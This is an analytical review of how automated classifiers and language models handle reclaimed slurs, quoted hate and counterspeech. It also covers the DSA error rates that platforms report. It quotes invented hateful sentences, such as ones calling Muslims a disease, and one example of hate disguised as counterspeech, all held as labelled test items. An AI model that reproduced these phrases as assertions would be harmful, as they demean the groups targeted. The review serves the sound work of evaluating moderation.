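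The systems' agreement with the majority vote, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system and at most 0.04. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have been correct 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, both with a longer prompt. Moderation systems did no better overall than general-purpose models.

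WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of a slur and nearly every derogatory one. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, usually under its "hate" category. That category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of personal characteristics, so it should not include a friendly greeting between two Black users.

Chance and Chang then tried to correct the systems by adding an explanation of reclamation to their input. For ShieldGemma, they added a sentence to the hate-speech policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average predicted probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma's F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, which is still below the 0.74 that a program would score by never flagging anything (a precision of 0.59 and a recall of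 1).

Adding the sentence had much the same effect as raising the threshold, which would also have let through more posts with reclaimed or derogatory uses. On average, it lowered the scores of reclaimed uses somewhat more than those of derogatory uses, so it may have helped a little. But the difference was small for the n-word (0.15 for reclaimed uses against 0.13 for derogatory ones), and for the b-word the scores of derogatory uses fell more (0.05 against 0.02).

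The other systems that accept instructions got a longer prompt defining reclaimed and derogatory use. With this prompt, F1 rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. In their explanations, the models repeated words from the definition of reclaimed use, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", even for posts they had labelled derogatory.

The longer prompt also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group, as the annotators had done. The shorter one did not, so a model could allow for a hostile outsider as the author, which the annotators had ruled out. The low scores with the shorter prompt therefore exaggerate the models' errors, and the gains with the longer one may come from this assumption as much as from the definitions.

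A more serious weakness is the majority vote itself. A standard formula, Spearman–Brown, estimates how closely the average votes of one panel would correlate with those of another panel of the same size:

reliability = nα / [1 + (n − 1)α]

Here n is the number of annotators and α is their agreement. The result is 0.71 for the b-word (n = 9, α = 0.211), 0.39 for the f-word (n = 6, α = 0.096), and effectively zero for the n-word, where α is slightly negative. The systems' agreement with the majority was also highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. Chance and Chang suggest that moderation systems are worst at understanding the language of Black users. That may be true, and the high flagging rates for reclaimed uses of the n-word support it, but it can't be inferred from the kappas, because even a perfect classifier would have a kappa near zero if another panel would have given different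 labels.

The choice of systems and posts limits the audit further. WildGuard's developers built it mainly to detect harmful requests to chatbots, so its result is weak evidence of how well it does that job, though still a good reason not to use it on tweets. Chance and Chang treat Llama Guard 3 as impossible to adjust by prompt, but it takes a list of forbidden categories as input, which a developer could try rewriting. They also report written explanations from OpenAI's moderation model, which normally returns only scores, so it is unclear how they obtained them. Only 146 of the 300 posts came directly from Twitter, and 141 came from *Learning from the Worst*, whose annotators invented texts to deceive a classifier.

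The best language models of late 2026 are well ahead of all those in the audit and may recognise more reclaimed uses. Testing them on these posts would not show clearly whether they do, because the labels are too uncertain to distinguish a good model from a very good one. A better test would use posts whose writers have explained what they meant.

### The MultiPRIDE competition

A larger test produced better results in some languages. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams tried to detect reclaimed terms for LGBTQ+ people. The 4,983 texts, in Italian, Spanish and English, are mostly tweets, though the English part also includes Reddit posts. Five native speakers judged each text, and the organisers tried to balance these groups by gender and LGBTQ+ identity.

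The table gives macro-F1 on the test set. The third column gives the score of a program that never predicts "reclaimed", calculated from the label shares in the whole corpus. The baseline is an encoder model that the organisers fine-tuned.

| Language | Share reclaimed | Never "reclaimed" | Baseline | Best team, text only | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 19% | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
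| Spanish | 15% | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| English | 9% | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

As in the audit, the systems did best in the language where annotators agreed most, which here was Italian. Italian also had the most reclaimed examples to learn from, and some of its words appeared almost entirely under one label. Altered spellings of one slur for gay men appeared only in reclaimed examples, perhaps because writers use them to avoid filters. "Trans" appeared in 451 test examples that were not reclaimed and only five that were. A classifier could get much of its score by memorising such words, but it would then misclassify a hostile tweet that used one of the altered spellings.

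The systems also did worse on reclaimed uses in English than their macro-F1 scores suggest. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.62, the fifth-best English result. The system's F1 was only 0.31 for texts with reclaimed uses, compared with 0.93 for the rest. It missed about two-thirds of the reclaimed uses, and about 70% of the texts it labelled as reclaimed were not.

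The "not reclaimed" category in this corpus includes neutral mentions of trans people as well as abuse, so a high score doesn't show that a system can separate reclaimed slurs from hate. The organisers also selected texts containing words such as "pride" and "rainbow" to find more reclaimed uses, and they acknowledge that systems may have learned to detect these words. Some of the English labels are doubtful. One example is labelled reclaimed although the writer uses a slur for trans people only when talking about repairing cars, and says that trans people deserve better than an abbreviation. The writer is declining to use the slur for people, which is not reclamation.

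Most teams fine-tuned encoder models. A language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, ranked first only in English, using a database of reclaimed terms. Few teams used language models as their main classifier, and those that did mostly chose small open ones, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models would perform.

### Inferring the author's identity

The meaning of a slur can depend on who uses it, so MultiPRIDE let teams working on Italian and Spanish tweets give their classifiers the short biography from each author's Twitter profile. This helped little at best. Ferrando and colleagues could compare results with and without the biography for 24 systems, of which nine improved, by at most 0.03, and 15 got worse. With biographies, the best score rose from 0.898 to 0.902 in Italian and fell from 0.78 to 0.74 in Spanish. Many biographies gave only general information, such as "Music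 lover" or "Madrid", which some teams thought had made their systems give less weight to useful clues in the tweet.

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to infer whether each tweet's author was LGBTQ+. They prompted the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 for a yes or no answer based on the tweet and the author's biography, then trained an encoder on the answers. They trained a second encoder to detect reclaimed slurs, and a small network set the weight of each encoder for each tweet.

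On the development data, this system had a macro-F1 of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a single encoder that read the same text. The differences are not statistically significant, so inferring identity had no clear effect on accuracy. The system also classified some openly hostile tweets as reclaimed, including one that hoped the coronavirus would "clean up" gay people. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that the information about the author may sometimes have outweighed the hostility in the text, though they could not confirm this.

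DeepSeek predicted that about 40% of the users in each language were LGBTQ+, but annotators labelled only 19% of the Italian tweets and 15% of the Spanish ones as reclaimed. Even correct predictions would therefore have left it unclear whether many tweets were reclaimed, since LGBTQ+ people also write neutral sentences about their community. Nobody checked the predictions against how the users would have identified themselves.

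These experiments used only a biography and a single tweet per author. A platform has far more information, including whom people follow and what they wrote before, and could probably guess an author's identity better. But Dorn and colleagues got only limited gains from stating the author's identity outright, which suggests that accurate guesses would not be enough. Chance and colleagues' annotators also disagreed about which posts to report when they were told to assume an in-group author.

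The privacy objection to predicting authors' identities gets stronger as the predictions become more accurate. Chance and colleagues oppose using such predictions to improve hate-speech detection because doing so supports surveillance infrastructure. A platform that stored them would have a list of people it believed to be gay or trans, which a government could demand or a hacker could steal. In the European Union, data about sexual orientation and ethnic origin have special legal protection. Tedeschini and Fasulo state that their encoder is not a tool for identifying or exposing anyone's LGBTQ+ identity, and they report no predictions about individual users.

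Judging slurs by a user's identity would also be unfair to some of the people it was meant to help. Someone who hides their sexuality from family or an employer would have posts removed that an openly gay person could publish. A hostile user could use slurs more freely by adding a rainbow flag to their biography.

The gain in accuracy is currently too small to justify inferring users' identity. Developers can still measure how often their classifier flags reclaimed slurs without profiling anyone. They could ask volunteers to contribute their own tweets and explain what they meant, as Oprea and Magdy did for sarcasm. The volunteers would label the tweets knowing who wrote them and why, and could decide how much to disclose.

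## Errors on quoted hate and counterspeech

People who condemn hate often quote it, so their tweets can contain the same words. These two invented tweets share a hateful phrase.

| Tweet | What the writer does with the phrase | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "Muslims are a disease and everyone round here knows it." | Asserts it | Hateful |
| "My neighbour tells his kids that Muslims are a disease. What a vile thing to teach a child." | Reports and condemns it | Not hateful |

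Philosophers would say that the first writer uses the phrase and the second mentions it. Using words means saying something with them, while mentioning them means talking about the words themselves or about someone having said them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Counterspeech, which answers, refutes or condemns hate, often mentions hateful language. A slur's meaning can depend on who wrote the tweet, but when a tweet quotes hate, readers can usually tell what the writer thinks from the rest of the sentence.

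A tweet that repeats someone else's hateful words can itself be hateful. For example, someone who tweets "My grandad always said Muslims are a disease, and he was right" is endorsing the statement they repeat. A classifier therefore has to detect both whether the writer is repeating someone else's words and whether they agree with them.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

People who reply to hate are the most obvious group at risk of being wrongly flagged. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also lists journalists and researchers who report hate, teachers who discuss it, lawyers who must quote it, and victims who describe what happened to them. It cites an earlier study in which a classifier flagged a person for announcing that they had deleted a comment calling a group dumb.

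Victims may lose the most when filters delete quoted slurs, since a tweet reporting that a stranger shouted a slur at someone's daughter is weaker without the slur. A filter that depends on slurs will delete that tweet but let politely worded hate through. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found this dependence in AutoMod, the live-streaming site Twitch's automatic filter. AutoMod missed up to 94% of the hateful messages in some datasets, but removed all of them once the researchers added slurs. This test used hateful messages, so it did not measure how often AutoMod removes victims' reports, though it suggests that AutoMod would often remove them.

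People often leave out quotation marks online, as in the second tweet in the table, which makes mentions harder to detect. Writers also tend to repeat only a fragment of the statement they are quoting. In the pairs of harmful statements and replies that Gligorić and colleagues studied, the longest run of shared words averaged 3.4 words. Quotation marks also don't prove that a writer disapproves of the words inside them. In "These 'refugees' all have new phones", they help express contempt for the people described.

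A quote-tweet shows another person's tweet beneath the writer's comment, so its meaning depends on both texts. Suppose someone quotes the first tweet in the table and adds "This is what my family reads every morning." A classifier that receives only the comment correctly labels it as not hateful, but it would give the same label to "Finally, someone said it", which endorses the tweet. If the developer joins each comment to the quoted tweet without marking who wrote which, the classifier may flag both quote-tweets because both contain the hateful sentence. Screenshots are harder still, because the quoted words are in an image.

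### Testing classifiers on replies to hate

Gligorić and colleagues measured how often classifiers flag counterspeech, using two collections that pair hateful statements with replies by human experts. One reply traces the claim that Jews are born greedy to medieval stereotypes. A perfect classifier would flag every hateful statement and none of the replies.

| System | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
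|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, ToxiGen version | 24.4% ± 10.0 | 77.8% ± 7.2 |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21.1% ± 7.5 | 33.3% ± 9.7 |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.0% ± 7.5 | 36.7% ± 9.2 |
| RoBERTa hate-speech model | 17.8% ± 7.5 | 26.7% ± 8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% ± 6.1 | 22.2% ± 8.1 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% ± 5.0 | 20.0% ± 7.5 |

The margins of error are wide because the samples are small. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/90, which suggests that the samples contained 90 replies and 90 statements. GPT-4's true rate of wrong flags could plausibly be from 4% to 14%, and Perspective's from 12% to 28%, so the systems' ranking is uncertain.

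Gligorić and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether each text used or mentioned hateful language. GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the replies as use. To test whether this mistake leads to wrong flags, they compared how often each model wrongly flagged the replies it had misclassified and those it had correctly classified as mention. Across these replies and a second set that corrected false claims about vaccines and other subjects, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misclassified and 4.5% of the others. For hate alone, the figures were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only an older version of GPT-3.5 showed a clear difference on hate (53.1% against 10.3%). The two errors tend to occur together, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other, because replies that repeat very offensive language may be hard to classify on both tasks.

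Quotation marks seemed to increase errors. GPT-4 flagged two of the seven replies that contained them (28.6%) and six of the 83 that did not (7.2%). Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word tend to quote more severe language. With only seven replies containing quotation marks, the difference is weak evidence at most.

Error rates also varied by target group. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of the replies defending Jews, 4.8% of those defending Muslims and 0.8% of those defending migrants. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar pattern, and it also caught 98% of the hateful statements about Jews but only 54% of those about migrants. It apparently flagged texts about some groups more readily, whether they attacked or defended the group. But it caught 96% of the hateful statements about disabled people and wrongly flagged only 4% of the replies defending them, so a model can catch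 most of the hate against a group without flagging many replies that defend it.

Gligorić and colleagues tried three prompts to teach GPT-4 that text quoting or paraphrasing hate to rebut it is not hateful. One explained this, another gave five labelled examples, and a third combined both with an instruction to reason step by step.

| Prompt | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements caught |
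|---|---|---|
| Definition of hate only | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| With explanation | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| With examples | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| With both, step by step | 1.6% | 77.6% |

The third prompt removed more than four-fifths of the wrong flags and missed only slightly more hate. But its examples closely resemble the test replies. One example calls it "incredibly ignorant" to claim that gay people are a burden. Expert replies also state their disapproval in full sentences, while a real reply to a hateful tweet may be "says who", so the gain on ordinary tweets is probably smaller.

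### Small models and newer ones

Melis and colleagues report worse HateCheck results for three small open models. The table shows the models' average error rates over all the definitions the researchers tried.

| HateCheck test | Correct label | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 93.8% | 76.6% | 84.8% |
| Counterspeech that refers to hate | Not hateful | 80.5% | 42.1% | 68.9% |
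| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 70.7% | 5.3% | 48.3% |
| Negated hate | Not hateful | 37.0% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Neutral mention of a group | Not hateful | 8.0% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Implicit hate | Hateful | 4.6% | 42.5% | 28.9% |
| Direct threats | Hateful | 0.4% | 2.0% | 5.3% |

All three models did worst on counterspeech that quotes hate, such as a sentence calling anyone who says "I hate gay people" a bigot. Mistral flagged three-quarters of these quotations, even though it missed over 40% of the implicit hate and flagged almost no neutral mentions. A general tendency to flag too much therefore can't fully explain its errors, and the quoted sentence evidently affected its decisions more than the condemnation around it.

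All these results are dated, since GPT-4 and the three small models are several generations old. The four recent models that Wang and Song tested reached a balanced accuracy of 95% to 97% on the whole of HateCheck. Two of its 11 tests of harmless text contain counterspeech, so a model that failed most of those cases could hardly have scored so high. But counterspeech was among the hardest tests in the Southeast Asian versions of HateCheck that Ng and colleagues published in 2026.

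Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built a newer test for Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Roman letters. It has 416 sentences, including 163 pairs on the same subject with opposite labels. In 72 of the pairs, both sentences also contain the same slur against a woman, and one condemns it. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly. This rule is sensible because a program that flags every slur would label half the sentences in those 72 pairs correctly but get credit for none of the pairs.

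On the 72 slur pairs, the best simple classifier labelled 93% of the sentences correctly but only 82% of the pairs. An unnamed frontier language model labelled all 416 sentences correctly. Yadav and Bhardwaj call this an optimistic ceiling, since the model helped create the test, and the sentences come from only 40 templates.

Some of the labels are also questionable. The sentence that means "She was called [slur]" is labelled misogynistic, and only the version that calls this wrong is labelled harmless. But the first sentence also only quotes the slur, and a victim, a witness or a reporter might write it. A model that reproduces this label would flag people who report abuse without condemning it. A better test would include neutral reports as a separate group and label them harmless.

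### When the error matters

Someone who answers a racist and loses their own tweet to a wrong flag, while the racist's stays up, may not reply next time. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) studied people whose first comment in one of 104 hateful Reddit communities contained hate. Those who received counterspeech were about two percentage points less likely to post in another discussion there than similar newcomers who received none. The study was not an experiment, and some of these people may have moved elsewhere, but it suggests that counterspeech has some value to other users, which careless moderation would destroy.

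The same error may have little effect on an average. Hickey and colleagues used Perspective to measure the toxicity of replies and found that counterspeech was 88% more toxic than replies containing neither hate nor counterspeech. Knowing of Gligorić's results, they checked whether quotations caused the difference. They deleted block quotes, which Reddit users mark with a special character, and replaced a list of common slurs with the word "person". The average toxicity of counterspeech barely changed, and they concluded that mentions of hate were probably too rare to affect it much.

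Much of the toxicity came from the counterspeakers' own words. One reply calls a newcomer a "dipshit" before defending trans women, and another is just "ok incel". Perspective correctly scored the first as toxic, since it measures rudeness rather than hate.

The check was incomplete because it left paraphrases and unmarked quotations in place. Hickey and colleagues also used a language model to find the counterspeech. If that model mistook some quotations for hate, the counterspeech group would have lacked the replies most likely to cause the problem. Still, a large effect would probably have been at least partly visible when the slurs and block quotes were removed. The result doesn't contradict Gligorić's, because a classifier can fail often on quotations even if few replies contain one.

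Quotation is also a minor source of error in ordinary tweets. In the larger Twitter sample of Tonneau and colleagues, as in *HateDay*, the main source of error was tweets that were offensive but not hateful. In the larger sample, these made up 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of scores.

Average toxicity is less reliable when the share of tweets quoting hate changes. After an attack on a group, these quotations can distort the average much as grief and anger distort average sentiment. If tweets that quote hate score 0.70 and all others score 0.20, an increase in that share from 5% to 30% would raise the average from 0.225 to 0.35, even if nobody had become more hostile.

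Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found an actual trend of this kind, caused by the word "you". They labelled 1.25 million news comments with Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 5.5 and compared the results with crowd workers' labels. Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". People say "you" more often deep in a conversation, so the share of toxic comments rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply in Haiku's labels, while it fell by 0.12 in the crowd's. Yue and Vance also proved that errors spread evenly over a conversation can only shrink such a trend. To create or reverse one, the errors must be more common in some places than in others, as quotation would be after an attack.

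This bias may also affect counterspeech. *Pinpointing Fine-Grained Relationships between Hateful Tweets and Replies* (Albanyan and Blanco, 2022) found that replies opposing a hateful tweet contained "you" significantly more often than other replies. A model that treats "you" as a sign of toxicity would probably flag too many of these opposing replies, though neither study tested this.

### Counterspeech as its own label

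One remedy is to train or prompt a classifier to distinguish between hate, counterspeech and other text. With only two labels, counterspeech is in the same "not hateful" category as football scores and greetings, which rarely contain slurs. With a third label, the model has to distinguish text by how the writer uses hateful words, and a platform can send uncertain cases to a moderator.

Hickey and colleagues used these three labels. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) on about 5,500 comments that GPT-4o had labelled, then asked it about each reply five times. People agreed with the "counterspeech" label 81% of the time when at least four of the five answers were "counterspeech", and 88% of the time when all five were. RoBERTa encoders reached a precision of only 0.26 to 0.34 on the first test set, even at their best thresholds.

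These figures don't measure how much counterspeech the model missed, because Hickey and colleagues preferred high precision to high recall. In preliminary checks, they found that precision fell by 15 percentage points when the comment being answered was not hateful. The three people who labelled the first test set agreed only moderately (Fleiss's kappa 0.52), so counterspeech isn't always easy for people to recognise either.

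### Showing the classifier the parent post

A reply such as "Where are you getting those facts from?" is hard to interpret without the tweet it answers. To measure how much that tweet helps, Albanyan and Blanco labelled 5,652 pairs of hateful tweets and real replies. 20% of the replies opposed the tweet. Of those opposing replies, 21% gave a reason and 38% attacked the tweet's author.

They then trained two encoders, BERT and BERTweet (a similar model trained on tweets), to detect the opposing replies. The table gives F1 for these replies.

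| Input | BERT | BERTweet |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweet only | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Reply only | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Adding the parent tweet helped a little, but Albanyan and Blanco do not report a significant improvement over the reply alone for either encoder. Using a model already trained on tweets helped more. Of 100 errors they examined, 32 involved sarcasm, irony or an implied meaning, and 12 depended on a picture or video that was not part of the model's input.

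The experiment may understate the value of context. Most of the replies (5,000) were to just 310 tweets, which limited the variety of parent tweets the encoders could learn from. The encoders were also detecting disagreement, not hate, so their scores don't measure how many wrong flags the parent tweet would prevent. The RoBERTa models in the Reddit study also received the parent comment and still performed poorly, so giving a model the context is not enough by itself.

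Context can even increase a bias. Haiku exaggerated the trend among replies by 1.29 percentage points per level without the parent comment and by 1.59 when Yue and Vance showed it the parent. With the parent visible, crowd workers found a stronger tendency for toxic comments to attract toxic replies, but all seven language models found a weaker one.

Developers should therefore test whether including the parent post helps, even though a moderator would want to see it. The case for including the quoted post is stronger for quote-tweets, because the comment alone is often unclear. The prompt should mark who wrote which words and ask only about what the second author wrote.

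### Exceptions in the policy

A classifier that follows a written policy can reliably exempt counterspeech only if the policy does. Gligorić and colleagues quote TikTok's 2023 rules, which banned harassment in reply to harassment but exempted "non-harassing counter speech". Many real replies would not qualify for this exemption, since 38% of the opposing replies in the Twitter study attacked the tweet's author. Under most definitions of hate speech, however, calling a racist an idiot is offensive rather than hateful, so a hate-speech classifier should not flag it.

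Some exceptions depend on a clear statement of disapproval. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI models that handle text and images, allows a model to produce counterspeech, or to document incidents "with clear rejection of prejudice". This rule is reasonable for a model's own output but poor for tweets, because a reporter may report a politician's words without comment, and a victim may assume that readers will disapprove without being told to.

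A careless exception can also let hate through. In the experiment by Melis and colleagues, the exception for offensive remarks helped Mistral with harmless sentences, but it raised the share of hate with altered spellings that Mistral missed to 29.2%, from 20.8% with no definition. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people could disguise hate as counterspeech to benefit from an exemption. An invented example is "It's wrong to call Muslims a disease. You can cure a disease."

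An exception for tweets should therefore cover quoting, paraphrasing or reporting hate to oppose, discuss or document it, with or without quotation marks. It should exclude quotations that the writer endorses. A developer can test it with about 50 groups of sentences that share a hateful phrase. Each group should contain an assertion, a condemnation, a neutral report and an approving quotation, and the classifier should pass a group only if it labels all four correctly.

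## Using the scores to moderate posts or to count hate

A platform that uses a classifier's score to decide what to do with a single post has to weigh the harm that each mistake would do. A researcher who counts hate combines thousands of scores to estimate a total. They can correct that total despite many wrong labels, but only if they know the classifier's error rates precisely.

### Choosing what to do with a post

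The earlier threshold of 0.8 was for a platform that can only remove a post or leave it up, and considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed hateful post. Most platforms have other options, such as showing the post to fewer people or sending it to a moderator. To choose between these actions, the platform can rate how bad each possible outcome of an action would be, multiply each rating by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. It then takes the action with the lowest total.

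Suppose a hateful post left online does 10 units of harm and a wrongful removal does 40. Restricting a post's reach does 5 units of harm if the post is harmless and 4 if it is hateful, because some people still see it. A moderator's check counts as 2 units of harm and is always right. The table gives the expected harm for a post with probability p of being hateful.

| Action | Expected cost | p = 0.10 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.85 | p = 0.97 |
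|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | 10p | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| Restrict its reach | 4p + 5(1 − p) | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Remove it | 40(1 − p) | 36.0 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Ask a moderator | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With enough moderators, the platform should leave up posts that score below 0.20, automatically remove those above 0.95 and have people check the rest. Without moderators, it should restrict the reach of posts that score between about 0.45 and 0.90 and remove those above 0.90. These thresholds work only if the scores are accurate probabilities.

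Moderators usually can't read every doubtful post, since even a tenth of one day's English tweets came to 5.1 million in *HateDay*. They prevent the most harm by checking posts for which every automatic action has a high expected harm. In this example those are posts with middling probabilities, so a queue that starts with the highest scores would waste time on posts the platform could safely remove automatically. Audience size also matters, because if ten times as many people will see a post, missing it might do 100 units of harm, and a check would be worthwhile at a probability of only 0.02.

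A platform can also warn the writer before a post appears. This suits posts with fairly low scores, because a mistaken warning delays a harmless writer by only a few seconds. A determined abuser will ignore the warning. The platform can also cover a post with a notice that readers can click through, which is useful for quoted hate because a victim's report stays available.

How much weight to give each kind of error is a value judgement that no experiment can settle. The weight should also vary with the content, since missing a call for violence during a riot does more harm than missing a sneer.

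X restricts the reach of hateful posts far more often than it removes them. Its country totals for the European Union from April to September 2024 add up to about 383,000 reach restrictions for hateful conduct and about 3,150 removals. Software alone imposed 71% of the restrictions and 4% of the removals. According to X, flagged posts go to a human reviewer unless a model's past accuracy justifies automatic action.

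### What appeals can and can't reveal

When a platform reverses a decision on appeal, it learns of a probable mistake with little extra work. In the same report, X says that appeals and successful appeals represent the possible error rate of its moderation. The table shows X's figures for English posts whose reach it restricted for hateful conduct. The last column is the product of the other two.

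| Who decided | Users who appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Restrictions known to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.1% | 56.8% | 1.8% |
| A person | 1.9% | 45.2% | 0.9% |

Neither 1.8% nor 56.8% is a good estimate of the software's error rate. The lower figure is right only if every restriction nobody appealed was correct, and the higher one only if the appealed cases are typical, although people who feel wronged are probably more likely to appeal. If one in ten wrongly restricted users appealed, and all of them succeeded, about 18% of the restrictions would be wrong. If only one in 20 appealed, again all successfully, about 35% would be.

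Many people never appeal because they don't notice that fewer people are seeing their posts, don't think a single post is worth the trouble, or don't expect a fair hearing. Reviewers may also reject valid appeals. Appeal rates for automated restrictions ranged from 0.0% for posts in Latvian and Slovenian to 15.4% for posts in Irish, and a low rate may mean that users have given up rather than that the classifier works well. Platforms also can't use writers' appeals to find hate that the classifier missed, because nobody appeals when their own post is left up without restrictions.

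Independent bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) provide a second check. One of them, described in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, accepts complaints about harmful posts that a platform left up as well as about removals, but it covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, not X. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes. The 52% can't be used as an error rate for moderation in general, because it covers only decisions that users cared enough to dispute outside the platform.

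Appeals are more useful for finding kinds of error and noticing sudden changes. A team that reads 200 successful appeals may find that many concern reclaimed slurs or quoted hate. X says it re-examines an automated rule when complaints or reversals change significantly. To estimate the error rate, a platform should have moderators recheck a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody appealed, without telling them the first decision.

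### The error rates that platforms report

The DSA requires very large platforms to publish data on their moderation twice a year. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). These reports include the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the figures for July to December 2025, which combine hate with all other kinds of rule-breaking.

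The three figures also show what kind of sample a platform probably used. If they come from the same set of posts, then:

1 − accuracy = violating share × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The violating share is the proportion of tested posts that break the rules. The first term in the brackets stands for missed violations and the second for false positives. The last column of the table gives the violating share obtained by solving the equation.

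| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube, user posts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100%, which is impossible |

X and TikTok apparently tested their systems mostly on posts that broke the rules, perhaps because they used posts that someone had already reported or flagged. X's figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.6%. At the same error rates, precision would fall from 99.8% to about 54% on a stream of posts in which only 0.7% broke the rules. High recall on posts already under suspicion is also weak evidence of how well the systems find violations that nobody has noticed.

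Snapchat's figures can't all describe one sample, so they may be averages over different countries or systems. The same could be true of other platforms, in which case the implied shares would be wrong. YouTube's recall is hundreds of times lower than X's, but the two companies almost certainly measured different things, so these numbers aren't a sound basis for ranking the platforms.

The breakdowns differ as well. Platforms are supposed to give separate figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram did. X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country. A public database of individual decisions should allow outsiders to check the reports, but X submits only decisions about illegal content. X reported making almost all of these decisions without automation and on the day the post appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

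Outside checks of X may become easier. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with its duties on transparency and researchers' access to data (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Researchers could then label their own random sample of posts, which would be better evidence than a platform's own accuracy figures.

Outside its DSA reports, Meta also publishes worldwide precision figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision above 90% for removals on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts. Both figures describe the same mistakes, but the second looks better because it is a share of all posts, nearly all of which are harmless and stay online. On 100 billion posts, 0.1% would be 100 million.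 Neither figure measures how much harmful content Meta missed.

An average over several months can also obscure a short rise in errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025.

### Meta's newer AI and its human reviewers

Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI already did half of Meta's content review by June 2026. In November, employees told The Guardian that the move from human reviewers to AI had been "a mess". Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises their complaints in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The systems often misread nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users find it harder than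 before to get a mistake corrected.

Meta rejected the criticism. It said that in its latest tests the newer systems made, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting on violating content, and found 10% more actual violations.

Meta compared AI with human reviewers, which is the right kind of test for deciding whether to replace them. But its statement omits the number of mistakes, the sample, who judged the correct answers, and separate results for each rule and language. An average can improve while hate-speech moderation gets worse. If human reviewers made 900 mistakes on scams and 100 on hate speech, and AI made 720 and 150, the total would fall by 13%, from 1,000 to 870, even though mistakes on hate speech rose by half. The only test Meta described in its 2025 report concerned accounts impersonating celebrities, where sarcasm and reclaimed slurs hardly matter.

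The employees' accounts are good evidence that serious mistakes happen, and they help show where to look for them. They can't establish how often the mistakes happen, because staff mostly hear about cases that have gone wrong, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs may judge the replacement harshly. Both sides could be right, because a system can make fewer mistakes than people on average and still fail often on nuanced posts in smaller languages. If appealing has become harder, a fall in successful appeals would be poor evidence that the systems have improved.

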